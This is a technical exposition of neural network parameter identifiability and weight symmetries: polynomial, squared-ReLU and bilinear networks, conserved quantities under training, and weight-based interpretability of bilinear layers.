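Suppose three neurons have the same input weights and the biases 1, 0 and −1. For any number λ, we can add λ, −2λ and λ to their readouts and subtract 2λ from the output bias without changing the function. No two of these neurons are identical, so a search for duplicates would miss this symmetry.

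Every polynomial satisfies identities like this one. If σ has degree k, the difference σ(t + 1) − σ(t) has degree k − 1. Taking differences k times gives a constant and involves k + 1 shifted copies of σ. One more difference gives zero and involves k + 2 copies. For squares this is

(t + 3)^2 − 3(t + 2)^2 + 3(t + 1)^2 − t^2 = 0

Any k + 2 shifted copies of a polynomial of degree at most k are linearly dependent, even if the shifts are not equally spaced, because polynomials of degree at most k have k + 1 coefficients.

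Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, built a general theory on such identities. They define an affine symmetry of an activation ρ as a relation

α_1 ρ(β_1 t + γ_1) + … + α_s ρ(β_s t + γ_s) = constant

in which no smaller selection of the copies is linearly dependent, even together with the constant function 1. The three-term identity for squares meets this definition. So does tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, which allows us to flip the signs of a hyperbolic tangent neuron's weights. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies ρ(t) = ρ(2t)/2 + ρ(2t − 1)/2. We can therefore split one such neuron into two, then split one of those, and so on without end.

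Each of these relations is a small network with a constant output that serves as a template for changing larger networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that such changes produce all equivalent networks, unless some network without internal symmetries computes the zero function. They rule out that exception for the hyperbolic tangent and a class of similar activations, which settled an open problem of Charles Fefferman's.

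For a polynomial of degree k, any k + 1 different shifts give an affine symmetry. Symmetries of this kind therefore require more neurons with parallel input weights as the degree increases.

In networks without biases, scaled copies take the place of shifted ones. For example, if σ(t) = t^2 + t, then σ(2t) = 3σ(t) + σ(−t). If σ has degree k and σ(0) = 0, any k + 1 scaled copies are linearly dependent, because σ has at most k terms. Whenever 2h ≥ k + 1, moving half of the copies to the other side of the equation gives two different networks with h neurons each that compute the same function. A theorem guaranteeing that all weights without idle or duplicate neurons are unique must therefore assume a degree of at least 2h.

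### Generic polynomials of high degree

*Learning on a Razor's Edge* proved in 2025 that, for a generic polynomial activation of sufficiently high degree, generic weights of a deep network have only finitely many equivalents. The theorem applies to networks without biases and with at least two neurons in every layer before the output, including the input layer.

Its proof starts from a polynomial with few, widely spaced terms. Certain parts of the network's output then equal the outputs of single-power networks with the same weights. Any other weights that give the same network output must reproduce all these parts. For each power alone, the only such weights are reorderings and rescalings of the original ones, and only finitely many rescalings work for all the powers together. If the theorem holds for this polynomial, it holds for generic ones of the same degree. No free scale factors remain,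 so the dimension of the function space equals the number of weights.

The required degree is enormous. If H is the largest hidden width and L the number of weight matrices, the degree must exceed

(12H)^(2(L−1)^(L−1))

For layers of ten neurons, the bound is 14,400 with one hidden layer and about 4.3 × 10^16 with two. According to the paper, the bound is likely to be extremely loose.

### From linear independence to unique weights

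In August 2026, Kohn and colleagues showed that the finitely many alternatives can be narrowed to one if a conjecture about polynomials holds. They conjectured that, for every number s, a generic polynomial σ of sufficiently high degree makes σ(p_1), …, σ(p_s) linearly independent whenever p_1, …, p_s are different, non-constant polynomials. Newman and Slater had proved a similar statement in 1979 for pure powers of degree above s(s − 2), provided that no two of the p_i are proportional.

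To see what this has to do with weights, suppose that two networks with one output compute the same function. Let p_1, …, p_h be the polynomials that enter the last activation in the first network, with readouts a_i, and q_1, …, q_h those in the second, with readouts c_i. Subtracting the outputs gives

a_1 σ(p_1) + … + a_h σ(p_h) − c_1 σ(q_1) − … − c_h σ(q_h) = 0

At most 2h different polynomials appear here. If the p_i are all different and their readouts are non-zero, linear independence forces each p_i to equal some q_j with the same readout. The last hidden layers therefore agree up to order, and we can repeat the argument one layer earlier. For networks without biases, the argument only needs a version of the conjecture in which σ and all the p_i are zero at the origin.

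Kohn and colleagues proved the conjecture for two polynomials, which covers networks with one neuron per hidden layer. For more polynomials, they required σ to have a degree that grows with the degrees of the p_i. This weaker result still settles networks with one hidden layer, where the p_i are linear. Kohn and colleagues state the sufficient degree for these networks as 7h^2, although their general formula gives 8h^2. The result also settles deep networks in which the activation degree rises steeply from layer to layer. With ten neurons per layer, the formula gives sufficient degrees of 800 for the first hidden layer and 472,210 for the second.

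They also found specific activations that work at any depth, including (t + 1)^k − 1. Without biases, every p_i is zero at the origin, so the polynomials p_i + 1 all have constant term 1 and no two of them are proportional. Newman and Slater's theorem then applies to their k-th powers. For hidden layers of up to ten neurons, k = 400 is enough. This activation is a pure power with a fixed bias of 1, minus a constant. A pure power allows free rescaling, which the fixed bias prevents, much as the fixed bias of 1/2 restricts the rotations for t^2 + t.

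### The October 2026 theorem

Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, removed the dependence on the degrees of the p_i. Let D be the largest width before the output, counting the inputs as a layer. Their theorem concerns networks without biases whose activation is a generic polynomial with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least

10D^2 − 9D + 4

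If D = 10, degree 914 is enough at any depth. The weights are then unique up to reordering neurons if and only if no neuron's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero and no two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights.

Only weights with such neurons remain ambiguous. The theorem covers all others, including special cases that generic results exclude. For example, three neurons whose input weights lie in one plane are uniquely determined here, although they can mix under a squared activation. Even neurons with proportional input weights remain distinct, although we could merge them if the activation were a pure power.

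Chang and Hendi argue by contradiction. If a linear relation existed for almost every σ of the given degree, we could change the coefficients of σ slightly in any direction and preserve the relation by adjusting the p_i and the factors in front of them. They use the Riemann–Roch theorem from algebraic geometry to count the directions available for these adjustments. Above the bound, the count gives a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative.

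The bound is probably not the best possible, and Chang and Hendi do not claim that it is. The scaled copies above show only that the degree must be at least 2h, or 20 for ten neurons. The number of inputs also seems to matter less than the definition of D suggests. In a version of the theorem with a separate activation for each layer, the degree required for each layer depends only on that layer's width. We can use the same generic polynomial in every layer, so a network with 768 inputs and hidden layers of ten neurons needs degree 914 instead of 5,891,332.

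For each depth, the theorem excludes a measure-zero set of exceptional activations. The union of these sets over all depths also has measure zero, so almost every polynomial of sufficient degree works at every depth. It remains open whether a single polynomial condition on the coefficients of σ can exclude all the exceptions, as the original conjecture requires. The theorem also gives no practical test for a particular activation, so explicit examples such as (t + 1)^400 − 1 are useful.

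Kohn and colleagues point out that networks with biases need a stronger statement, in which the constant 1 is also linearly independent of σ(p_1), …, σ(p_s). The cancelling shifts show how this independence fails at low degrees. Chang and Hendi's theorem does not include the constant.

### What skip connections remove

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Dahlgren and colleagues consider networks in which every layer has d neurons and computes

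f_ℓ(x) = σ(W_ℓ f_(ℓ−1)(x) + b_ℓ) + f_(ℓ−1)(x), starting from f_0(x) = x

A proof from October 2026 shows that, for a generic polynomial activation of degree 5 or more, no other weights give the same function as a generic choice of weights. Even reordering the neurons changes the function. The result holds with or without biases, and the required degree does not depend on width or depth.

Reordering the neurons fails because neuron i adds its activation to coordinate i of the vector that the skip connections carry. To reorder the neurons, we would have to reorder this vector in every layer. Godfrey and colleagues had already noted that layers joined by skip connections must all undergo the same change of basis. Here the first vector in the chain is the input, which we cannot change, so this change of basis must be the identity.

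For the same reason, rotations of squared neurons are no longer symmetries. With a single squared layer and no biases, output i is x_i + (w_i·x)^2, which determines w_i up to its sign.

For deeper networks, the proof compares degrees. In two equivalent networks with the activation t^k, let p and p′ be the polynomials that neuron i of the last layer receives, and let u and u′ be the polynomials that the skip connection adds to its output. Then

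p^k − (p′)^k = u′ − u

If p has degree R, then u and u′ have degree at most R. The left side has p − p′ as a factor, and also p + p′ if k is even. Unless one of these factors is zero, the left side has degree at least (k − 1)R, which is more than R for k ≥ 3. So p′ equals p, or possibly −p if k is even, and u′ equals u. We can then remove the last layer and repeat the argument. Without biases, a slightly sharper degree count extends the argument to squares.

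For even powers, the only freedom left is to flip the signs of a neuron's input weights and bias together, and for odd powers there is none. For a generic polynomial with several terms, the proof first shifts the variable to remove the second-highest term. From degree 5 on, the t^2 and t^3 terms both remain after the shift, and together they rule out sign flips.

These results depend on each layer having only one matrix. The residual blocks in transformers compute something closer to x + Aσ(Wx), which has a second matrix, A. In such a block, we can still reorder the hidden neurons, or rescale them if σ is a single power, and adjust A to keep Aσ(Wx) the same. The skip connection therefore doesn't break these symmetries.

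Special weights can have extra freedom even in the networks of Dahlgren and colleagues, who leave a full classification open. With two squared layers of width two and no biases, the network that computes the identity function has all its weights equal to zero, and no other weights compute it. But suppose that the second neuron of the first layer receives αx_1, the second neuron of the second layer receives βx_1, and the first neuron of the first layer has zero weights. The second output is then

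x_2 + (α^2 + β^2)x_1^2

The network's output depends on the weights α and β only through α^2 + β^2, so we can change them from 3 and 4 to 5 and 0 without changing the output. The two neurons belong to different layers, but they take the same input and add their squares to the same coordinate, so we can rotate their weights as we would for two squared neurons with one output.

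## Squared ReLU: rescaling a neuron by a factor and its square

Squared ReLU, max(0, t)^2, equals t^2 for positive t and zero for negative t. Cutting off the negative half removes most of the symmetries that squared neurons have. Squared neurons with one output can be rotated into one another without changing the network's function, whatever their weights are, but squared ReLU neurons with random weights can only be reordered and rescaled.

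A neuron with input weights w, bias b and readout weights a contributes a max(0, w·x + b)^2 to the output. For any positive c,

(a/c^2) max(0, cw·x + cb)^2 = (a/c^2) c^2 max(0, w·x + b)^2 = a max(0, w·x + b)^2

so the weights (cw, cb, a/c^2) give the same neuron as (w, b, a). The bias has to scale with w, because otherwise the neuron would switch on at different inputs. For ordinary ReLU, the readout weights change by a factor of 1/c instead of 1/c^2.

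As with ordinary ReLU, c cannot be negative. A neuron with w = 1, readout weight a = 1 and no bias outputs 9 on the input 3. With w = −1, it outputs 0 on that input for every value of a.

### What rescaling changes

Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor preserves

- the direction of w, including its sign;
- the direction of a;
- the product |a||w|^2, which we will call the neuron's strength;
- the set of inputs that activate the neuron, which are those with w·x + b > 0.

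It changes |w|, |a| and the size of the activation. Take the network

f(x) = 8 max(0, x_1)^2 + max(0, 2x_2)^2

On the input (1, 1), the activations are 1 and 4, so the second neuron ranks first. Now multiply the first neuron's input weight by 4 and divide its readout weight by 16:

f(x) = 0.5 max(0, 4x_1)^2 + max(0, 2x_2)^2

The activations are now 16 and 4, so the ranking has reversed, but the contributions to the output are still 8 and 4. An analyst comparing neurons on a given input should therefore multiply each activation by |a|. To compare them without choosing an input, the analyst can use their strengths, which are 8 and 4 here.

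### Why the neurons usually cannot mix

Godfrey and colleagues' theorem on intertwiner groups covers squared ReLU, so no mixing matrix works for every next layer. A particular next layer could still allow mixing, as it does for pure squares, but the function's second derivatives show why it usually does not.

The second derivative of max(0, t)^2 jumps from 0 to 2 at t = 0. The matrix of second derivatives of output j therefore jumps by 2a_j w w^T across the boundary w·x + b = 0, where a_j is the neuron's readout weight to that output. If no other neuron has the same boundary, no other term can cancel this jump, so the function determines both the boundary and a_j w w^T.

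Hu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *ReLU^k Neural de Rham Complexes*, prove the independence that this argument relies on. They study function spaces for solving differential equations, built from neurons with fixed input weights and the activation max(0, t)^k. If the neurons' boundaries are all different and all cross the region of interest, the only combination of the neurons that equals a polynomial of degree k or less is the one with all coefficients zero. Their proof differentiates k + 1 times, which removes the polynomial and leaves a separate spike on each boundary.

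We can turn this into a uniqueness result for one hidden layer. Suppose that a network has h neurons with different boundaries and non-zero readout weights, and that another network with h neurons computes the same function. The second network must have exactly one neuron on each boundary, with the same jump. Apart from its scale, the only thing that can still differ is which side of the boundary is active, so (w, b, a) may have become (−w, −b, −a). Since

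−a max(0, −t)^2 = a max(0, t)^2 − at^2

this flip subtracts a(w·x + b)^2 from the output. A group of neurons can therefore flip only if their terms a_i(w_i·x + b_i)^2 add up to zero, or to a constant that a trained output bias can absorb.

The weights that meet this condition form a set of measure zero, so a squared ReLU network with one hidden layer is identifiable for generic weights at any width, even with a single output. The only requirement is that the network has biases or at least two inputs, because with one input and no biases all the boundaries coincide.

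Special weights can meet the condition. In the network

2 max(0, x_1)^2 + 2 max(0, x_2)^2 − max(0, x_1 + x_2)^2 − max(0, x_1 − x_2)^2

the corresponding pure squares cancel. We can therefore reverse the signs of all input and readout weights without changing the function. Each neuron then responds to exactly the inputs that it ignored before.

No published identifiability theorem appears to exist for squared ReLU, even though the argument for one hidden layer is short. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 survey lists results for hyperbolic tangent, Gaussian and ReLU networks, among others, but none for squared ReLU. For deep ReLU networks, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that weights satisfying certain rank conditions are identifiable among generic weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling. One step of the proof rules out flipped neurons in the last hidden layer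 because they would add a non-zero linear function to the output. With squared ReLU, the added function would be a sum of squares of the neurons' inputs. Extending the proof to squared ReLU would also require handling curved boundaries, since the second hidden layer already receives quadratic functions.

The uniqueness result also assumes that we know the function on both sides of each boundary. A neuron that is active on every input in the data acts as a pure square on those inputs, and several such neurons with parallel readout vectors can rotate without changing the network's output on the data.

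### Opposite pairs

The neurons can also mix if two of them share a boundary and face opposite ways. Because

max(0, t)^2 + max(0, −t)^2 = t^2

two neurons with input weights w and −w and equal readouts act as one squared neuron. Hu and colleagues exclude such pairs from their theorem for this reason. If a network contains two pairs with the same readouts, their total is a(w·x)^2 + a(v·x)^2, and we can rotate w and v as for pure squares.

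For example, four neurons with input weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and readouts 1 compute x_1^2 + x_2^2. Rotating the pairs by 53 degrees gives the input weights (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). On the input (1, 0), only the first neuron is active before the rotation, with activation 1, while the first and fourth are active after it, with activations 0.36 and 0.64.

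A group of g pairs with equal readouts has g(g−1)/2 dimensions of rotation. If the two neurons of a pair have different readouts a and a′, we can write their sum as

(a + a′)/2 · t^2 + (a − a′)/2 · t|t|

The first term is a pure square and could mix with others. The second term's second derivative jumps at t = 0, which fixes the boundary. So the pair can rotate freely only if the two neurons have equal readouts after we rescale them to the same input length.

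Because a pair of squared ReLU neurons can compute a square, the earlier identity (t + 1)^2 − 2t^2 + (t − 1)^2 = 2 also gives a relation between six neurons, two for each square. This relation is an affine symmetry in the sense of Vlačić and Bölcskei. Their proof that such symmetries account for all equivalent networks does not cover squared ReLU.

An analyst can find opposite pairs by computing the cosine between the input weights of every two neurons, with the bias included as an extra coordinate. Two neurons form an opposite pair if their cosine is −1, and comparing their rescaled readouts shows whether the pair acts as a pure square.

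### How training sets the scale

Although the function leaves each neuron's scale open, gradient flow keeps track of it. Multiplying w by 1 + ε changes the neuron's contribution by a factor of about 1 + 2ε, while multiplying a by 1 + ε changes it by exactly 1 + ε. If g_w and g_a are the gradients of the loss with respect to w and a, it follows that

w·g_w = 2 a·g_a

Under gradient flow, |w|^2 changes at the rate −2w·g_w and |a|^2 at the rate −2a·g_a. Therefore

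|w|^2 − 2|a|^2

stays constant for every neuron throughout training. Zhao and colleagues derive this balance law for all activations that scale with some degree α, with α in place of the 2. For ReLU the conserved quantity is |w|^2 − |a|^2. If the neuron has a bias, b^2 joins |w|^2.

Rescaling by c changes the conserved quantity to c^2|w|^2 − 2|a|^2/c^4, which strictly increases with c, so only one scale gives each value. The initial weights set that value, so together with the final function they determine |w| and |a|.

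The popular Glorot initialization gives the entries of each weight matrix a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. In a layer with 768 inputs, 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, both matrices have the same variance, so |w|^2 and |a|^2 both start near 0.4 and the conserved quantity starts near −0.4 for every neuron. Zhao and colleagues note that common initializations confine such quantities to a small range, so training reaches only a small part of the set of equivalent minima.

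The law is only approximate with finite steps. One gradient descent step with step size η changes the quantity by η^2(|g_w|^2 − 2|g_a|^2), which is small when η is small.

### Weight decay and the two-thirds power

Weight decay on both layers adds (λ/2)(|w|^2 + |a|^2) to the loss for each neuron. Under gradient flow, the difference |w|^2 − 2|a|^2 then shrinks as e^(−2λt), so the neuron approaches the balance |w|^2 = 2|a|^2. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.001, the difference falls by a factor of e in about 5,000 steps.

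We reach the same balance by asking which scale costs least. Let p be the neuron's strength |a||w|^2. Then |a| = p/|w|^2, and we have to minimize

|w|^2 + p^2/|w|^4

Setting the derivative with respect to |w|^2 to zero gives |w|^6 = 2p^2. At this scale |a|^2 is half of |w|^2, and the total is

(3/2) · 2^(1/3) · p^(2/3) ≈ 1.89 p^(2/3)

Weight decay on both layers has the same minima as a penalty of about 0.945λ times the sum of (|a||w|^2)^(2/3) over all neurons. In the first example of this section, the neuron has w = (1, 0) and a = 8, so its squared weights sum to 65. Rescaling that shrinks the readout to about 1.59 and lengthens the input weight vector to about 2.24 reduces this sum to 7.56.

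For ReLU, the same calculation gives λ|a||w|, which is proportional to the size of the neuron's contribution. The two-thirds power for squared ReLU grows more slowly, so the penalty is lower when strength is concentrated in few neurons. Replacing one neuron of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5 in the same directions raises the penalty by 26%, and replacing it with four of strength 0.25 raises it by 59%. Merging neurons whose input weights and biases point in the same direction therefore always lowers the penalty.

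Balance also lets us compare the strength of neurons by their norms. Since |w|^2 = 2^(1/3) p^(2/3), the stronger of two balanced neurons has both the longer input weights and the longer readout weights. An analyst should check how close |w|^2/|a|^2 is to 2 in the trained network before relying on this.

### Why a cubic penalty makes pure squares easier to train

The last calculation also applies to pure squares, except for the direction of w, because they have the same scaling rule. In a one-output square network with trained readouts, the two-thirds penalty also removes the rotation. Suppose two neurons have readout 1 and input weights w and v that are not perpendicular. A small rotation in one direction or the other makes their lengths more unequal while keeping |w|^2 + |v|^2 the same, and this lowers |w|^(4/3) + |v|^(4/3). Neurons of opposite sign must also be perpendicular, by the argument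 for fixed readouts. At any minimum, the input weights of all active neurons are therefore perpendicular to each other, so they are eigenvectors of S.

If the non-zero eigenvalues are all different, the function then determines the neurons. Kazemipour and colleagues designed a penalty to achieve this, but ordinary weight decay on both layers does the same. When two eigenvalues are equal, as for x_1^2 + x_2^2, the corresponding neurons can still rotate.

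However, Bartan and Pilanci prove in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* that finding the best weights for a one-output square network with weight decay on both layers is NP-hard for any number of neurons, in the limit of weak regularization. They reduce phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector u from measurements of the form (x·u)^2, to this training problem.

The two-thirds penalty is not convex in S. The functions x_1^2 and x_2^2 each have a penalty of 1.89, but their average, (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2, has a penalty of 2.38. If the penalty were convex, its value at the average of two functions could not exceed the larger of its values at the two functions.

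Bartan and Pilanci replace the squared lengths with cubes and penalize |w|^3 + |a|^3. With the strength p fixed, the smallest penalty over all rescalings is then 1.89p. In general, penalizing the q-th powers of both lengths gives a minimum proportional to p^(q/3), because the neuron's contribution has degree two in w and degree one in a. The minimum is therefore linear in p only when q = 3. A ReLU neuron's contribution has total degree two, so ordinary weight decay already gives a minimum linear in the strength.

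With the linear penalty, the smallest penalty of any network that represents S is proportional to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of S, which is convex. We can write S = Z − Z′, where Z and Z′ are positive semidefinite, and minimize the loss plus a multiple of tr Z + tr Z′. This is a semidefinite program, and standard solvers find its global minimum in polynomial time. The eigenvectors of the solution give the neurons, and n neurons are always enough.

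In one experiment, Bartan and Pilanci used a teacher network with ten squared neurons to generate 100 training examples, each with ten inputs. The semidefinite program found the optimum much faster than stochastic gradient descent, which in some runs ended at a local minimum.

The gain in tractability has a cost for interpretation, as these examples with pure squares show:

| Penalty | x_1^2 with one neuron | x_1^2 with four equal neurons | 4x_1^2 + x_2^2, one input per neuron | Same function, rotated by 53 degrees |
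|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared lengths, readouts fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared lengths, both layers | 1.89 | 3.00 | 6.65 | 6.94 |
| Cubed lengths, both layers | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.45 | 9.45 |

The two-layer rows scale each neuron to minimize its penalty. The cubic penalty is the same for the rotated network as for the original, as is weight decay with fixed readouts. The solver therefore returns eigenvectors as neurons only because the last step of the method computes them.

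For squared ReLU, a cubic penalty is also linear in each neuron's strength. But the semidefinite program no longer applies, because S does not determine the function when each neuron outputs zero on half of the inputs.

### AdamW and normalization layers

People usually train language models with AdamW or another optimizer that does not follow the plain gradient. AdamW adds to the Adam update a separate step that shrinks all weights by the same fraction. This step alone would shrink |w|^2 − 2|a|^2 toward zero as before, but the Adam update does not preserve the quantity. Suppose a neuron has one input and one output, with w = a = 1, and the loss gradient is positive for both weights. Adam's first step lowers both weights by about η, which raises the quantity from −1 to about −1 + 2η. A gradient descent step would change it only by an amount proportional to η^2.

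We can estimate where AdamW settles if we ignore the noise from mini-batches. Suppose that Adam divides all of a neuron's input-weight gradients by about r and all its readout gradients by about s. The average update must cancel the shrinking, and combining this with w·g_w = 2 a·g_a gives

r|w|^2 = 2s|a|^2

This matches the earlier balance only if r and s are equal. Otherwise the scale depends on the typical gradient sizes of the two layers, which change when we rescale the neuron. Noise also lengthens both weight vectors. The two-thirds penalty is therefore a rough guide for networks trained with AdamW, and the claim that |w|^2 is twice |a|^2 should be checked by measurement.

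The effect of normalization on this symmetry depends on where the normalization layer sits. Transformers commonly normalize the vector x before it enters the hidden layer. This changes the x that the neuron receives, but the same rescaling of w and a still leaves the neuron's output unchanged, and the balance law still holds under gradient flow.

If batch normalization sits between the weights and the activation, it divides each neuron's input by its standard deviation over the batch, so multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the function. Zhao and colleagues list this symmetry in their survey. Because of it, the gradient is perpendicular to w, and gradient flow alone keeps |w| constant. Weight decay can shrink w without changing the function, so there is no trade-off between the two layers and the two-thirds penalty does not apply.

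When a layer normalizes the whole hidden vector, the normalization cancels a rescaling only if all neurons are scaled by the same factor, because changing one neuron's scale also changes the normalized values of the others.

### Squared ReLU in language models

In 2021, So and co-authors found squared ReLU through an automated search for efficient transformer architectures, which produced a model called Primer. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron models and Modded-NanoGPT, a small transformer, among the models that now use squared ReLU.

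Zhu and colleagues measured the share of activations that are exactly zero in the feed-forward layers of two such models. In a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model, the average was 92.7%, and none of the 256 evaluation batches fell below 91.7%. In a Modded-NanoGPT model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training, although the loss has no term that favors zeros. By storing only the non-zero values for the backward pass, they reduced memory per token by about 30% in both models without losing precision.

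Rescaling does not affect these percentages, because a positive factor never switches a neuron on or off. If 92.7% of Nemotron's activations are zero on average, at most 7.3% of its neurons can be active on every token and so behave like pure squares on the data.

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the zeros to a drift of the weights early in training. Before training, a neuron's readout weights are random and unrelated to the labels, so increasing its activation increases the error on average. Gradient descent therefore lowers activations. In layers whose inputs are non-negative activations, it does so by making the weights more negative. The drift appeared even when the training data were pure noise.

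Their proof covers only ReLU at initialization, but the same calculation works for squared ReLU with one hidden layer and the squared error. If the input p to a neuron is positive, the expected gradient with respect to p is 2p^3 times the average of |a|^2, which is also positive. In their experiments with GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, 84% of the values entering the activation were negative with squared ReLU and 89% with ReLU. Squared ReLU therefore produced fewer zeros there, and its test loss was lower, 3.251 against 3.290.

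The networks with squared ReLU also had much larger activation spikes. In the second layer of GPT-nano, the range of activations was 42 with ReLU, but 1,055, 249 and 178 in three runs with squared ReLU. Since the smallest activation is zero, the largest values before squaring are the square roots of these numbers, about 32, 16 and 13. These are all smaller than 42, so the spikes come from the squaring and not from larger inputs to the neurons.

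The size of a spike also depends on how the neuron is scaled. Dividing a neuron's input weights by 5 and multiplying its readout weights by 25 would turn an activation of 1,055 into 42.2 and leave the network's function unchanged. A spike alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron matters, because the neuron's effect also depends on its readout weights. Spikes can still cause practical problems, for example by exceeding the range of a low-precision format.

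Shvetsov and colleagues removed the spikes by capping activations at 50. The capped networks reached a test loss of 3.236 in all three runs, while the uncapped ones ranged from 3.233 to 3.251. A cap of 15 gave a slightly worse loss of 3.242. Capping also removes the rescaling symmetry, because multiplying w by c changes which inputs reach the cap, and no change to the readouts can undo this. The function of a capped network therefore determines |w| and |a| separately.

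Squared ReLU depends heavily on normalization. In a plain image classifier without normalization, its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance, while ReLU reached 47%. It also failed in a convolutional network with batch normalization. Its accuracy in the plain classifier rose to 45% with LayerNorm and 48% with RMSNorm, the two normalization methods common in transformers. On the vision transformer MaxViT-Tiny, squared ReLU scored 62% and ReLU 70%, and capping squared ReLU at 50 closed most of the gap. These tests used small models, and Shvetsov and colleagues leave open whether capping also helps models with billions of parameters.

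## Bilinear layers and reading features off trained weights

A squared neuron multiplies a linear function of the input by itself, while a bilinear unit multiplies two different ones. The unit has two input weight vectors, w and v, and computes (w·x)(v·x), which is a difference of two squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = (p·x)^2 − (q·x)^2, with p = (w + v)/2 and q = (w − v)/2

A bilinear layer with h units is therefore a squared layer with 2h neurons, which come in pairs with opposite readouts.

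Most current language models contain gated linear units, which compute (w·x)σ(v·x) with an activation σ. Dropping σ gives a bilinear layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how dropping σ affects the loss in six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on short, simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated unit. After the same training time, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

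### What leaves a product unchanged

The product does not change if we exchange w and v, or if we multiply w by a non-zero number c and v by 1/c. A quadratic polynomial factors in only one way, up to order and constants, so a single unit with a fixed readout has no other symmetries.

Scaling by c = e^t replaces p by (cosh t)p + (sinh t)q and q by (sinh t)p + (cosh t)q, which is the same hyperbolic rotation as in the one-output square network. Exchanging w and v reverses the sign of q, and c = −1 reverses the signs of both p and q. Together these changes form O(1,1), the group that preserves the difference of the two squares.

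If the readout can also change, we can rescale w and v independently, so a bilinear unit has two dimensions of rescaling, while a squared neuron has one. In a gated unit with SiLU activation, we can rescale only w, and exchanging w and v changes the function.

With one output, different units can also mix. For example,

x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 = (x_1 + x_3)x_2 + x_3(x_4 − x_2)

If all readouts are 1, the layer computes h squares minus h other squares, and mixing the vectors inside the squares with any matrix in O(h,h) preserves the output. When the 2h input weight vectors are linearly independent, the equivalent weights, including readouts, form a set of dimension 2h^2, and rescaling accounts for only 2h of these dimensions. For ten units, 180 of the 200 dimensions come from mixing.

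A second output usually stops units from mixing with one another, as it does for squared neurons. If the 2h vectors are independent and no two units have parallel readout vectors, the eigenvector method for several outputs finds the plane spanned by each unit's w and v. Factoring the quadratic form on that plane gives w and v up to order and scale. The two squares inside a unit can still mix, because their readouts are always parallel.

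### From an output direction to eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues use a bilinear layer's weights to find features, meaning patterns in the input that the layer responds to, without running the network on any data. They first choose a direction u in the output space, such as the score for the digit 5. If unit i has the readout vector a_i, the output along u is x^T S x with

S = (u·a_1)(w_1v_1^T + v_1w_1^T)/2 + … + (u·a_h)(w_hv_h^T + v_hw_h^T)/2

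Pearce and colleagues call S an interaction matrix, because its entries give the effect of each pair of inputs on the chosen output. It is the same matrix that describes a square network with one output. They then compute its eigenvalues λ_i and its eigenvectors e_i, scaled to length 1, and write the output along u as

λ_1(e_1·x)^2 + … + λ_n(e_n·x)^2

Each eigenvector is a candidate feature, and the size of its eigenvalue measures its importance. Because the response is a square, an input that matches either the positive or the negative part of an eigenvector produces a large response. If it matches both, their contributions cancel.

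When there is no obvious output direction to choose, a singular value decomposition of the whole layer can provide one. In a digit classifier, the most important direction found this way separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5.

### Strokes, edges and a hidden target

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). Each classifier consists of a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear classification head. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit had a noticeable magnitude. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The leading eigenvectors for clothing resemble edge detectors, such as one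 for the gap between trouser legs.

The features were also fairly reproducible, with the leading eigenvectors having cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 across five training runs. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy.

Without regularization, the eigenvectors had large entries at the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely active, which suggests overfitting. Adding random noise to the inputs removed these entries. Weight decay changed the eigenvectors little but shrank many small eigenvalues towards zero, as expected from a penalty on the size of the factors. The main text of the 2024 paper describes the spectra of noise-trained models as lower in rank, but in the appendix's measurements, noise increased the number of important eigenvalues.

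In one experiment with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They found one large positive eigenvalue for the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. This is a favourable case for the method, because the rule is close to a single square. The network needed biases to learn the decision threshold. Without them, it relied on quadratic patterns that did not generalize.

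Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct images that, added to any digit, push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. The eigenvectors for one digit are perpendicular to each other, but they overlap with those for other digits, so adding an eigenvector could activate several features at once. They therefore took the ten leading positive eigenvectors and computed their pseudoinverse, whose rows each activate one eigenvector and none of the other nine. The resulting images reduced accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, even in a classifier trained with noise. This is causal evidence that the directions affect the classifier's output, although it does not show that other directions would affect it less.

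### A negation circuit in a language model

The outputs of a language model's middle layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features therefore come partly from data, even though the interaction matrices come from the weights.

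In the six-layer story model, Pearce and colleagues examined a feature that activates after words like "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. They acknowledge that they picked this example by hand.

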